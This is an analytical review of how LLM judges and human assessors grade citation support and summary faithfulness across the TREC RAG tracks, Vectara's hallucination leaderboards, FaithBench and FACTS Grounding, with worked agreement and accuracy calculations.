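To score a whole answer, Thakur and colleagues count full support as 1, partial support as 0.5 and no support as 0, then average these scores in two ways. Weighted precision is the average over the citations, and weighted recall is the average over all the sentences, including those that cite nothing.

In their example, an answer has three sentences. One passage partly supports the first sentence, another fully supports the second, and the third sentence has no citation.

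weighted precision = (0.5 + 1) ÷ 2 citations = 0.75

weighted recall = (0.5 + 1) ÷ 3 sentences = 0.5

Precision and recall differ only when an answer has sentences without citations. One of the organisers' baseline runs, which used GPT-4o to write the answers, scored 0.65 on precision but 0.40 on recall because many of its sentences had no citations.

The graders checked only the first citation, so a system could follow one good citation with 19 irrelevant ones and lose no precision. Precision would have penalized citing too much, as Thakur and colleagues say it does, if the graders had checked every citation.

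### Fair agreement on labels, close agreement on rankings

The conference version of the study, *Assessing Support for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025), breaks down the labels that assessors gave from scratch.

| | GPT-4o: none | GPT-4o: partial | GPT-4o: full | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessor: none | 13.7% | 15.1% | 5.9% | 34.7% |
| Assessor: partial | 2.8% | 11.9% | 9.8% | 24.5% |
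| Assessor: full | 1.5% | 8.9% | 30.4% | 40.8% |
| Total | 18.0% | 35.9% | 46.1% | 100% |

The diagonal adds up to 56%, which Thakur and colleagues call good agreement, but they give no kappa for the full set of labels. The totals in the table imply a chance agreement of 34%, which gives a kappa of (0.56 − 0.34) ÷ (1 − 0.34) = 0.33, or only "fair". Agreement reached 72% for the pairs where assessors saw the model's label, and the same calculation gives a kappa of about 0.57 for those pairs.

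Most of the disagreement between GPT-4o and the assessors involves the middle of the scale. The assessors chose "no support" almost twice as often as GPT-4o did, while GPT-4o chose "partial support" more often. When the two differed, GPT-4o gave the higher label 70% of the time.

Of the citations that assessors labelled "no support", GPT-4o gave the same label to 39%, called 44% partial and called 17% full. A filter that removed only what GPT-4o labelled "no support" would let through six in ten of these citations. A filter that kept only what GPT-4o labelled "full support" would let through 17% of them, but it would also remove a quarter of the citations that assessors considered fully supportive. Merging "partial" and "none" into a single failing grade raises agreement to 74% and kappa to 0.47.

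Another model also overused the middle label, but this made its scores too strict rather than too generous. In *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (2026), an automatic scorer initially labelled 40 of 100 cited claims as partly supported, while two human annotators gave that label to 10 and 3 of them. The scorer applied "partial" to claims that the annotators considered supported.

GPT-4o did much better at ranking the runs. On the questions that assessors graded from scratch, Kendall's tau between its ranking and theirs was 0.884 for weighted precision and 0.892 for weighted recall, so it put about 94% of pairs of runs in the same order. Its labels averaged 0.11 higher than the assessors', but the order stayed largely the same because it scored every run higher. The best run, for example, scored 0.87 with GPT-4o and 0.79 with the assessors. For single answers, tau was only 0.47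 on precision and 0.54 on recall.

One run, "webis-manual", does not fit this pattern. It ranks last under the assessors' labels, with a precision of 0.08, but its precision is 0.70 under GPT-4o's labels. Missing human labels probably explain the gap, because the average answer length in the published tables is 1.7 sentences for the human assessment and 14.1 for the model's. The published tau of 0.884 matches the tables only without this run; including it would lower tau to about 0.84.

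### Re-examining 537 disagreements

A kappa of 0.33 doesn't show who was wrong, so Thakur and colleagues had an independent person label a random sample of about 15 disagreements per question, 537 pairs in all, from scratch. They also gave the pairs to a second model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, with the same prompt as GPT-4o.

| | Assessors worked from scratch | Assessors saw GPT-4o's label |
|---|---|---|
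| Independent reader matched GPT-4o | 51% (kappa 0.29) | 52% (kappa 0.27) |
| Independent reader matched the assessor | 31% (kappa −0.03) | 37% (kappa 0.07) |
| Independent reader matched neither | 18% | 11% |
| Llama's kappa with GPT-4o | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| Llama's kappa with the assessor | −0.20 | −0.06 |

A label picked at random from the three would match the assessors' label a third of the time, and GPT-4o's equally often. The reader matched the assessors about that often and matched GPT-4o clearly more often.

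However, the assessors chose "no support" for 47% of the disputed pairs, both models chose "partial support" for about half, and the independent reader chose "full support" for half. The reader was more generous than the assessors, and GPT-4o's labels were closer to the reader's than the assessors' were, but the reader did not confirm GPT-4o's preference for "partial support".

### An assessor's mistake and a model's

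Some of the assessors' mistakes are obvious. One sentence in an answer about Taylor Swift says that her first Hollywood romance, with the singer Joe Jonas, was age-appropriate because both were 19. The cited passage supports the whole sentence, giving both ages as 19 and calling the romance "perfectly age-appropriate". GPT-4o chose "full support", but the assessor chose "no support". Thakur and colleagues attribute such mistakes to careless reading, since assessors sometimes missed facts in the middle or at the end of a passage.

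Assessors also made the opposite mistake. One gave full support to a sentence about Swift dating Harry Styles soon after a break-up, although the passage introduced her past relationships without supporting that claim. GPT-4o correctly chose "no support". Thakur and colleagues suspect that assessors sometimes relied on what they already knew, which would mean they were grading factuality when the task was to grade faithfulness to the passage.

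The example of a model's mistake is less clear. A sentence says that Swift's youth and inexperience played a part in her relationships, and that "some partners" reportedly took advantage of her naivety. The cited passage describes one relationship, with John Mayer, in which Swift felt that this had happened. The assessor labelled the pair "full support" and GPT-4o labelled it "partial support". Thakur and colleagues side with the assessor, and most readers would probably find the citation adequate. But the passage mentions only one partner, and full support requires it to back all of the information in the sentence, so GPT-4o's label is defensible. The number of mistakes a judge makes on such pairs depends on how literally one reads "all".

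Other errors by GPT-4o are easier to classify. It confused police with security specialists. It sometimes overlooked a claim at the end of a sentence and so chose "full support" too readily. It also chose "partial support" for passages that shared a sentence's theme but backed none of its claims, which helps explain why it used "no support" so rarely.

### Can the model stand in for the assessors?

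Thakur and colleagues write that their results suggest LLM judges "can be a reliable alternative for support assessment". The run-level correlations are good evidence for using the model to rank systems, but the re-examination is weaker evidence for trusting its individual labels.

The sample contains only pairs on which GPT-4o and the assessors disagreed, which made up 44% of all pairs when the assessors judged from scratch. On the other 56%, the independent reader would have agreed with both or neither, so those pairs cannot change the difference between them. If the sample is representative, GPT-4o's lead of 20 percentage points on the disputed pairs therefore shrinks to about nine points on the whole set (0.44 × 20). The sample also leaves out any errors that GPT-4o and the assessors shared, such as both calling a misleading citation fully supportive.

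The result also depends on one reader's labels, which no second person checked. The conference version calls this reader an expert, but the reader's preference for "full support" could have decided the outcome. A stricter reader might have agreed with the assessors on many of the same pairs. Two or three readers working separately would have shown how much the result depended on the choice of reader.

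The study also does not report how often two NIST assessors agree on an ordinary sample, so GPT-4o's 56% cannot be compared with a human rate on the same task. In *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki*, two annotators choosing from four options gave the same verdict on 91 of 100 claims (kappa 0.74). They were told to distinguish strictly between "supported" and "partial", and the claims came from a small research collection, so TREC's task may be harder. But their result shows people can agree on support far more often than GPT-4o agreed with the assessors.

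Llama's agreement with GPT-4o adds little evidence that GPT-4o's labels are correct. Thakur and colleagues mention it alongside the independent reader's agreement as a point in GPT-4o's favour, but both models labelled about half of the disputed pairs "partial support", while the human reader did not. If both models overuse that label, they can agree with each other and still be wrong.

The same worry extends to the systems under test. In *Auto-Judge*, a benchmark for comparing judges of cited answers, Farzi, Hagen and colleagues (2026) warn of circularity, in which a judge rewards a system for working in a similar way to itself. For instance, a system that used GPT-4o to check its citations before submitting them would have removed the ones GPT-4o rejects and kept those it wrongly accepts. They also warn of self-preference, in which a judge favours answers it wrote itself. The TREC scores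 allow a rough check of this, because the names of four runs suggest that GPT-4o wrote the answers. In the from-scratch condition, GPT-4o ranked none of the four higher than the assessors did, and it ranked one 20th that the assessors had ranked 13th. These runs show no sign of favouritism, but four are too few to settle the matter.

### When assessors see the model's label

Exact agreement rose from 56% to 72% when assessors could see GPT-4o's label. Two likely reasons are that the label helped them notice things they would otherwise have missed and that it drew their answers towards it. The two conditions used different questions, so some of the rise could also reflect easier material.

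Seeing GPT-4o's label raised agreement most for "partial support", the label on which people and model had differed most. When GPT-4o chose this label, assessors agreed in 33% of cases if they could not see its choice and in 59% if they could. Agreement rose only from 66% to 76% for "full support" and from 76% to 84% for "no support". Anchoring would produce this pattern, since "partial support" is an easy label to accept when one is unsure. But the same pattern would appear if seeing GPT-4o's label had led assessors to notice supporting details they had overlooked.

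The assessors changed 28% of the labels, and in 6.3% of all cases they replaced "full support" with "no support". Thakur and colleagues take this as a sign that assessors mostly overruled obvious mistakes. The re-examination suggests otherwise, because the independent reader agreed with GPT-4o in 52% of the remaining disagreements and with the assessor in 37%. If most of these disagreements had been clear errors by GPT-4o, the reader should have sided with the assessors who corrected them.

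Greater agreement on labels did not bring the rankings closer together. Tau for the runs was lower when assessors saw the labels (0.792 for precision and 0.822 for recall) than when they worked from scratch. This may be because assessors saw labels for only 14 questions, compared with 22 judged from scratch, and averages over fewer questions are noisier.

In its guidelines for the 2024 track, TREC had planned to have NIST assessors correct a model's support labels. This makes sense if the corrections improve the labels, but as with EvalAssist, agreement between the model and assessors who have seen its labels is not an independent test of the model. A companion study, *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025), gives some reason to doubt the benefit of such corrections. It examined relevance, which is whether a passage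 addresses the user's question, and found that giving assessors help from a model did not appear to increase correlation with fully manual grading. The added human work therefore brought no obvious gain.

A cleaner experiment would give the same pairs to two groups of assessors, show the model's labels to only one group, and deliberately make some of those labels wrong. If that group accepted many of the wrong labels, that would demonstrate anchoring. If it corrected them and also caught more of the errors that people usually miss, that would show the labels help.

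### The 2025 tracks

TREC compared a model with people again in 2025. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes longer questions of several sentences, such as a request to explain how pay, inclusion, business and training shape sport. The judge was gpt-oss-120b, the open-weight model that AutoJudge used in the DRAGUN track. NIST's assessors and the model separately graded support on 17 questions, using the same three labels and again checking only the first citation.

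Upadhyay and colleagues report a high correlation between the model's and the assessors' rankings, and call the model a reliable substitute for manual evaluation at the level of whole runs. The published scores support this, with a Kendall's tau of about 0.84 on weighted recall for the 55 runs that both graded.

The newer judge, gpt-oss-120b, was no stricter than GPT-4o. It gave all 55 runs a higher weighted recall than the assessors did, by 0.13 on average, but the gap varied between runs. One run scored 0.48 with the assessors and 0.79 with the model, which moved it from 17th place to sixth. Such jumps matter to a team that wants to know whether its own system has improved, even when the overall ranking is sound. The overview doesn't report agreement on individual labels, so we can't tell from it whether gpt-oss-120b improved on GPT-4o's 56%.

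A sister track, RAGTIME, required reports based on news in Arabic, Chinese, English and Russian. Its rule for support was stricter, since a sentence counted only if every document it cited fully supported it. *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues, 2026) compared largely manual scores with those of Auto-ARGUE, an automatic grader running on a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Tau between the two sets of run scores was only 0.663 on sentence support, and Auto-ARGUE gave much higher support scores. For one run, it marked 96% of sentences as supported, compared with 56% under the mostly human labels.

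Lawrie and colleagues conclude that accurate citation is fast becoming a solved problem for systems that include reasonable checks. This conclusion fits Auto-ARGUE's scores better than the assessors'. Even the best run had support for only 64% of its sentences, according to the mostly human labels.

The human labels are also incomplete, because an error in distributing the work meant that the assessors labelled only 17,071 of the 25,032 pairs of sentences and documents. OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini labelled the other 7,961. When the organisers tested it on 1,000 pairs that assessors had labelled, its precision was 0.815 and its recall was 0.814. The organisers report that their own agreement with the assessors was similar on a small sample they checked by hand. If this holds for larger samples, the organisers and assessors also disagree on a substantial share of pairs, and no judge could match the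 assessors much more closely without copying their individual habits.

The 2025 RAG track also had a separate task in which models graded relevance on a scale from 0 to 4. The best entries matched the assessors' grades only 30% to 34% of the time, and the highest kappa was 0.21. These figures don't measure agreement on support. A passage about college scholarships may be highly relevant to a question about athletes' pay and still fail to support a particular sentence that cites it. The relevance scale has five levels, and its upper grades depend on how many parts of a long question the passage covers, which leaves more room for disagreement than the three support labels for a single sentence.

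All these judges predate the strongest models of late 2026. TREC's 2026 Auto-Judge track, which accepted entries until 14 October, tests newer methods on that year's runs. Its main task is to score and rank whole systems, which judges have already done well, and labeling single citations is optional.

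## Vectara's hallucination leaderboards: finding unfaithful statements in summaries

Vectara, a company that sells software for retrieval-augmented generation, grades whole summaries against whole articles, whereas the TREC assessors checked one sentence at a time against one passage. It ranks language models by how often their summaries contain a hallucination. Since 2023 its main leaderboard has used HHEM, a small classifier that Vectara trained for this one task. In 2025 the company added a second leaderboard that uses FaithJudge, an LLM judge whose prompt includes human annotations of other summaries. FaithJudge's verdicts match human judgments far more often than HHEM's do, but it works only on articles that people have already annotated.

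### HHEM and the main leaderboard

HHEM, the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model, is named after Simon Hughes, who led its development. It takes an article and a summary and returns a number between 0 and 1. A model's hallucination rate is the percentage of its summaries that score below 0.5, which Vectara counts as hallucinations. HHEM isn't an LLM judge, because nobody gives it a criterion or a list of options. The open version, HHEM-2.1-Open, has only 110 million parameters, so running it on thousands of summaries takes little compute.

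*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version of Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard*, which covered more than 130 models and used short articles, with a median of 217 words, from sources such as BBC News, CNN and Wikipedia. By August 2025, the leading models had hallucination rates between 0.6% and 0.9%, a difference of about three summaries across roughly 1,000 articles. One of these models was Vectara's own Mockingbird-2-Echo.

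In November 2025 Vectara moved the leaderboard to more than 7,700 new articles, some as long as 32,000 tokens, from fields such as law, medicine and finance. About half are difficult texts, such as a manual's explanation of how a chip reads its pins at startup. Vectara instructs the models to keep each summary within a fifth of the article's length and not to infer anything or use their own knowledge.

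Hallucination rates rose sharply. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, had the lowest rate at 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had just released, had a rate of 13.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Grok 4 all exceeded 10%. The leaderboard doesn't show why these stronger models did worse, because HHEM returns a score without a reason. They may have contradicted the articles more often, or drawn sensible inferences that the instructions ruled out.

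Vectara calculates each model's hallucination rate only from the articles that the model agreed to summarise. A model could therefore lower its rate by refusing hard articles, so Vectara also publishes each model's answer rate. Its chart of the top 25 excludes models that answered less than 95% of the time.

Vectara has a commercial interest in the leaderboards because it sells access to HHEM and to a tool that corrects hallucinations. Its announcement of the new leaderboard ends by recommending both. It keeps the articles private, which stops developers from training on them but also stops outsiders from checking the verdicts. The announcement gives no figure for how often HHEM agrees with people on the new articles. Even so, Vectara's own researchers have produced some of the most damaging evidence about HHEM.

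### FaithBench: articles on which detectors disagreed

Much of that evidence rests on *FaithBench*, a collection of 75 articles, each summarized by ten models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1. Bao, Li and colleagues (2025) took the articles from the first leaderboard. They ran five detectors over the summaries, including HHEM and two GPT models acting as judges, and kept the articles on which the detectors disagreed most. They reasoned that human annotators needn't spend time on obvious hallucinations. Because FaithBench consists of hard cases, its hallucination rates are far above those in ordinary use.

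Eleven annotators, most of them specialists in hallucination detection, marked each stretch of text that the article did not support and gave it one of three labels:

- **Unwanted:** the text contradicts the article, or adds something that is neither in the article nor known to be true.
- **Benign:** the article does not support the text, but world knowledge, common sense or logic does, so a reader would accept it.
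- **Questionable:** people may disagree about whether it is a hallucination at all.

A summary with no marks is "consistent". Otherwise it takes the most severe label of any text in it.

The annotators' instructions include an example of a benign hallucination. An article reports that President Biden visited Japan, and the summary reads "Joe Biden was in Japan today". The article never gives his first name, but few readers would object to the addition. In another example, an article reports that 23% of students at the University of Mississippi belong to minorities and that its international students come from 90 nations. The summary describes the student body as diverse, which is a reasonable conclusion but is not stated in the article.

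The questionable cases are minor, such as a summary that says a train was "almost 3 hours" late when the article says 2 hours 45 minutes. Unwanted ones can be plain inventions. One passage mentions a song called "Hourglass" by the duo Disclosure and, separately, an album called *Hourglass* by James Taylor, and GPT-4o's summary said the song was on the album. Some of the source passages are meant to cause this kind of mistake.

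The models' ranking depends on whether benign additions count. GPT-4o ranks first if only unwanted hallucinations count, with 40% of its summaries affected. If all three kinds count, GPT-3.5 Turbo ranks first and Claude 3.5 Sonnet falls from joint third to seventh, because 21% of Claude's summaries contain benign additions and nothing worse. Someone who wants a readable news digest might still prefer Claude, but a lawyer summarising a contract probably would not.

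The annotators agreed fairly well on which summaries were consistent and which were unwanted, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.75. With questionable cases as a third category and benign ones counted as consistent, alpha fell to 0.58. Both figures were measured after a round of discussion. When the annotators worked independently, agreement was sometimes as low as zero, because even specialists overlooked hallucinations that a colleague had found.

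FaithBench allows a rough check on the first leaderboard. GPT-4o had unwanted hallucinations in 30 of its 75 summaries, the fewest of the ten models. Even if it had no others on the leaderboard's 1,000 or so articles, its rate would be about 3%, several times the rates at the top of the leaderboard in August 2025. The leading models by then were mostly newer than GPT-4o and may have been better, but HHEM probably also missed many hallucinations.

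### Whole summaries and single claims

A detector can check a summary as a whole, or a program can first split the summary into claims for the detector to check one by one. Summary B of the library notice would become four claims: the library is the oldest in the county, it will close on 3 June, it is closing for roof repairs, and members can return books at the town hall. The notice supports the last three but not the first, so the summary fails.

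Splitting a summary into claims makes each check simpler and shows which claim is wrong, but it also gives the detector more chances to make a mistake. If the detector wrongly rejects 3% of supported claims, independently, it will reject about 26% of faithful summaries with ten claims (1 − 0.97¹⁰). Splitting can also remove the context that made a claim true.

Tamber and colleagues compared the two approaches on FaithBench and three older datasets with human labels. AggreFact combines earlier collections of graded summaries, and the part used here contains summaries by models that predate ChatGPT. RAGTruth contains responses by models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2, and the part of TofuEval used here contains topic-focused summaries of meetings. The table gives balanced accuracy for five of the detectors. When judging whole summaries, the four large language models used a prompt from Google DeepMind's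 FACTS Grounding benchmark.

| Detector | Four-dataset average: whole | Four-dataset average: claims | FaithBench: whole | FaithBench: claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM-2.1-Open | 65.8% | 67.1% | 52.6% | 66.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58.6% | 67.8% | 60.9% | 60.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.4% | 72.3% | 66.6% | 58.9% |
| GPT-4o | 76.6% | 73.0% | 65.9% | 65.3% |
| o3-mini-high | 75.0% | 72.1% | 68.8% | 67.4% |

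GPT-4o had the highest average in the full comparison, 77.4%, using a different prompt on whole summaries. The highest figure on FaithBench was 68.8%, from o3-mini-high, an OpenAI reasoning model released in January 2025 and run at its high reasoning setting. HHEM, applied to whole summaries as it is for the leaderboard, reached 52.6% on FaithBench, barely better than chance. That comparison is a little unfair to HHEM, since it was one of the detectors whose disagreements determined which articles FaithBench included.

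On average, splitting summaries into claims helped the smallest models in the table and slightly hurt the larger ones. A plausible reason is that small models handle long summaries poorly, while large models handle them well and gain too little from splitting to offset the extra chances of error. The large language models also had a different prompt for claims, and its wording may explain part of the gap.

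Bao and colleagues found the opposite for GPT-4o, which reached 62.3% on FaithBench with RAGAS, a toolkit that splits text into claims, but only 52.2% when it read whole summaries with the FACTS prompt. Tamber and colleagues report 65.9% for the same model on the same collection with nearly the same prompt. Most of this 14-point difference probably comes from the scoring. Bao and colleagues counted questionable cases as hallucinations and benign ones as consistent, and they used the most severe label that any annotator gave. Tamber and colleagues excluded both questionable and benign cases and used the most severe label that a majority gave.

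The advantage of splitting also disappeared when Bao and colleagues examined single sentences. RAGAS with GPT-4o fell to 50.0%, no better than chance, at identifying which sentences contained hallucinations. It may have fallen partly because they counted as consistent any sentence that RAGAS had not checked. Still, a developer who wants to delete false statements needs to know where they are, not just whether the summary contains any.

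### How FaithJudge uses human annotations

FaithJudge leaves the summary whole and gives the judge more to read. Tamber and colleagues tested it on FaithBench in four steps:

1. They took an article and its ten summaries, in which human annotators had already marked the hallucinations.
2. They put nine of the summaries in the judge's prompt, along with the marked text, the related parts of the article and the annotators' labels.
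3. The judge read the tenth summary without its annotations and classified it as consistent or hallucinated.
4. They compared the verdict with the human label, then repeated the process with each of the other summaries in turn.

To grade a new model, Vectara has it summarise the same articles and shows the judge the existing annotated summaries. In the "Hourglass" case, annotators marked GPT-4o's invented link between song and album, so a judge shown that annotation is unlikely to miss the same link in another model's summary.

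With o3-mini-high as the judge, the 750 verdicts were as follows.

| Human label | Judge: consistent | Judge: hallucinated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwanted | 74 | 322 | 396 |
| Questionable | 29 | 38 | 67 |
| Benign | 50 | 34 | 84 |
| Consistent | 176 | 27 | 203 |

The headline figure uses only the first and last rows:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (322/396 + 176/203) = ½ × (81.3% + 86.7%) = 84.0%

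The same model reached only 68.8% without annotations, and most of the improvement comes from catching more hallucinations. As Tamber and colleagues added annotated examples to the prompt, the judge detected more of the hallucinated summaries and accepted only slightly fewer of the consistent ones.

But the examples show mistakes that earlier models made on that particular article, so they will help less when a newer model makes a different one. The 84% comes from summaries by the ten original models, and FaithJudge may do worse on summaries by later models. Checking this would require people to annotate the newer summaries by hand.

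The method is also laborious to extend, because every article needs its own human annotations. To cover the 7,700 articles of Vectara's main leaderboard with the same number of summaries per article, people would have to annotate about 77,000 summaries.

### Ambiguous cases and missed hallucinations

The 84% leaves out the 151 questionable and benign summaries, a fifth of the collection. Balanced accuracy on the articles in the FaithJudge leaderboard fell to 77.6% when Tamber and colleagues counted these summaries as hallucinated. The judge handles these cases inconsistently. It flagged 34 of the 84 benign summaries and passed the rest. Adding a separate "benign" label didn't help, since the judge gave it to only 10 of the 84. Tamber and colleagues therefore use FaithJudge only for two-way verdicts.

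They also warn that FaithJudge under-reports hallucinations. It missed 74 of the 396 summaries that annotators had labelled unwanted, and the shortfall was clearest for Command-R, Mistral and Qwen, which were among the models that hallucinated most. Overall it flagged 421 summaries, slightly more than the annotators had, because false alarms and ambiguous cases offset the misses. But these errors still narrow the measured gap between models, because those that hallucinate more have more hallucinations to miss, while those that hallucinate less have more clean summaries to flag by mistake. By Collot and colleagues' rule, a true gap of ten points between two models would shrink to about seven (0.867 − 0.187 = 0.68).

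FaithJudge still ranks models reasonably well. Ten models form 45 pairs, and FaithJudge ordered six of these differently from the human annotations of all three kinds, which gives a Kendall's tau of about 0.73. Tamber and colleagues count 16 reversed pairs for the HHEM leaderboard, a tau of about 0.29. However, the table that Bao and colleagues published for the same ten models implies only five reversals for that leaderboard. The two papers combine the annotators' labels differently, and the leaderboard's order may have changed between them, so the count of 16 is weak evidence against HHEM's ranking.

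The FaithJudge leaderboard covers 511 responses per model, including summaries from FaithBench and RAGTruth, answers to questions, and descriptions of businesses written from Yelp data. Among 12 models in the published table, an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest hallucination rate, 7.6%, and Llama 3.1 8B had the highest, 28.4%. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate was 14.9%, although it and Llama each hallucinated in 32 of the 72 FaithBench summaries. Most of the difference comes from the business descriptions, where Llama hallucinated in 77 of 150 and GPT-3.5 Turbo in 23. The table's separate columns for each task are therefore more useful to someone who needs only summaries.

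The rates also depend heavily on the judge. Tamber and colleagues had three models grade one another and themselves. As judges, o3-mini-high flagged 52 of Gemini 2.0 Flash's responses as hallucinated, Llama 4 Maverick flagged 71 and Gemini itself flagged 31, so Gemini's rate ranged from 6% to 14% for the same text. There was no sign that judges ranked their own responses too highly. Gemini ranked o3-mini-high narrowly ahead of itself, o3-mini-high ranked Gemini first, and Llama ranked itself last.

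### FACTS Grounding: an average of several judges

Google DeepMind's FACTS Grounding uses several judges to reduce the effect of any one judge's bias. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,719 tasks, each with a document of up to 32,000 tokens, a request, and an instruction to answer only from the document. An answer fails if a single claim lacks support. In the first version, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each graded every answer, and a model's score was the average of its three pass rates, with no vote among the judges on individual answers.

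A model could do well on such a test by giving almost no information. When asked why a company's revenue fell in the third quarter, it might reply that the company "faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue", which is faithful but doesn't explain the fall. The judges therefore also check whether an answer addresses the request, and fail it if it doesn't. Vectara's rule on refusals solves only part of this problem, because a vague summary still counts as an answer.

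Jacovi and colleagues tried seven prompt templates for each judge on 402 answers with human labels, and the results depended heavily on the template. GPT-4o wrongly labeled 32% of the unfaithful answers as faithful with one template and 98% with another. The team chose templates by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for faithful and unfaithful answers. Each F1 score combines how often the judge is correct when it assigns that label with the share of answers in that class that it finds.

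Balanced accuracy would have favored a different template for Claude. The chosen template passed 45% of unfaithful answers and rejected 11% of faithful ones, for a balanced accuracy of 72%. Another template passed only 21% of unfaithful answers but rejected 22% of faithful ones, for a balanced accuracy of 78%.

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) introduced a second version in December 2025, which keeps the tasks but replaces the judges with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. The team tested candidate judges on 320 answers with human labels. Their published precision and recall imply the following counts, with one of the old judges included for comparison.

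| Judge | Unfaithful answers caught, of 68 | Faithful answers rejected, of 252 | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33 | 42 | 75.9% | 65.9% |
| GPT-5 | 46 | 69 | 71.6% | 70.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (old judge and prompt) | 10 | 3 | 80.9% | 56.8% |

Gemini 1.5 Pro had the highest plain accuracy of the judges tested, yet it missed 58 of the 68 unfaithful answers. The new judges are better, but Gemini 2.5 Flash still missed more than half of the unfaithful answers, and GPT-5 rejected over a quarter of the faithful ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash got about one answer in four wrong, but its errors in each direction partly cancelled, so it passed 77% of the answers, close to the 79% that people passed. GPT-5 passed only 64%, which makes the average of the two judges about eight points too strict on this sample.

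Gemini 2.5 Pro came first on the leaderboard with 74.2%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Flash (69.9%), GPT-5 (69.6%), Gemini 3 Pro (69.0%) and Claude Opus 4.5 (62.1%). The two judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, are therefore in second and third place, and the top four models all come from the companies that made them. This might be self-preference. Averaging two judges dilutes it but can't remove it if both have it, and the second version no longer includes a judge from a third company. But OpenAI's GPT-5.1 scored only 50.0% and its o3 only 36.2%, so the judges do not favour everything from their own makers. Human grades for a sample of the leading models' answers would help to settle the question.

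These scores aren't comparable with Vectara's rates, because the FACTS tasks call for longer answers, evasive answers count as failures, and the judges reject many good answers. Surprisingly, though, on both leaderboards Gemini 3 Pro was less faithful to its source than some older Google models. The leaderboards use different documents and different kinds of grader, so this result is probably not an accident of either method.

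### Do human labels follow the strict rule?

All these accuracy figures depend on the human labels being right. Zhang and colleagues found unsupported sentences in summaries that human graders had passed. They call this leniency towards mostly correct summaries averaging bias, and they also tested whether the labels of whole datasets show it.

They scored each sentence 1 if the judge called it supported and 0 if not, and combined a summary's scores in two ways. The minimum applies the strict rule, under which one unsupported sentence fails the summary, while the mean gives partial credit. A summary with scores of 1, 1 and 0 has a minimum of 0 and a mean of 0.67. They calculated how strongly each result correlated with the human labels across a dataset. If the human graders followed the strict rule, the minimum should correlate better with their labels. If the mean does at least as well, that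 suggests they gave partial credit.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a judge's mistakes distort the minimum more than the mean. If the judge wrongly rejects one sentence in a faithful ten-sentence summary, the minimum drops from 1 to 0, but the mean drops only to 0.9. Such errors could therefore make strict graders look lenient.

They give an error threshold for each dataset and prove that if the judge mislabels a smaller share of sentences than the threshold, its mistakes alone can't put the mean ahead. The threshold is 17.5% for the part of AggreFact based on CNN and Daily Mail articles and 32.2% for the rest of AggreFact. It is 50% for HaluEval and for DiverSumm, a collection with longer summaries.

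Zhang and colleagues then measured the judges' actual error rates. An annotator labelled all 492 sentences in 100 randomly chosen summaries, 25 from each benchmark, without seeing the judges' verdicts or the original labels. The best of the five judges, Qwen3 32B, disagreed with the annotator on 10% to 14% of sentences, depending on the dataset. The worst, Llama 3.1 8B, had its highest disagreement rate, 28.6%, on the part of AggreFact where the threshold is 32.2%. Every judge's error rate was below the threshold on every dataset.

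The correlations for Qwen3 32B, and the number of judges for which the mean did better, were:

| Dataset | Minimum | Mean | Judges with a higher mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact, CNN and Daily Mail | 0.39 | 0.41 | 3 of 5 |
| AggreFact, other sources | 0.19 | 0.24 | 5 of 5 |
| DiverSumm | 0.40 | 0.41 | 3 of 5 |
| HaluEval | 0.39 | 0.47 | 5 of 5 |

Only the HaluEval gap is clearly larger than its margin of error, because the dataset has 20,000 summaries. But averaging by graders is a less convincing explanation for this gap than for the others. HaluEval contrasts reference summaries from CNN and the Daily Mail with hallucinated ones that ChatGPT wrote. Zhang and colleagues note that the reference summaries often contain stray website text, which could make a "faithful" summary unfaithful even if no grader weighed good sentences against bad ones.

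The small gaps elsewhere don't rule out lenient grading either. In a simulation with a perfect judge, the mean led the minimum by only 0.03 on the CNN and Daily Mail part of AggreFact, even when 60% of the labels followed the lenient rule. On DiverSumm, the two tied when 40% of the labels followed it.

A human reviewer checked sentences that all five judges had rejected in summaries labeled "faithful". The reviewer confirmed that 24 of 27 were unfaithful in HaluEval, 22 of 28 in the non-CNN part of AggreFact, 10 of 13 in the CNN part and 5 of 10 in DiverSumm. Some "faithful" labels are therefore wrong, but the labels don't show whether the graders overlooked the unfaithful sentences or noticed and accepted them.

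### The effect on accuracy scores

Wrong labels of this kind put a ceiling on the score of a good judge. Take an invented benchmark with 100 summaries labelled faithful and 100 labelled unfaithful, where 30 of the first group contain an unsupported sentence that the graders let pass. A flawless judge flags those 30 and all of the second group:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (70/100 + 100/100) = 85%

A lenient judge passes every summary that is mostly right. It therefore passes all 100 in the first group, and if it catches only 80 in the second, it scores 90%, which is higher than the flawless judge's score.

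The figure of 30 is a rough estimate for the non-CNN part of AggreFact, where all five judges flagged something in 40% of the "faithful" summaries and the reviewer confirmed about four-fifths of the flagged sentences in the sample. In the CNN part, all five flagged only 2%, which would lower a flawless judge's score by about one point. Grading errors therefore affect some datasets more than others, and an average over several datasets, such as GPT-4o's 77.4%, mixes the judge's errors with the graders' in unknown proportions. A developer who picks the judge that agrees most with the graders may get the one that best imitates lenient grading.

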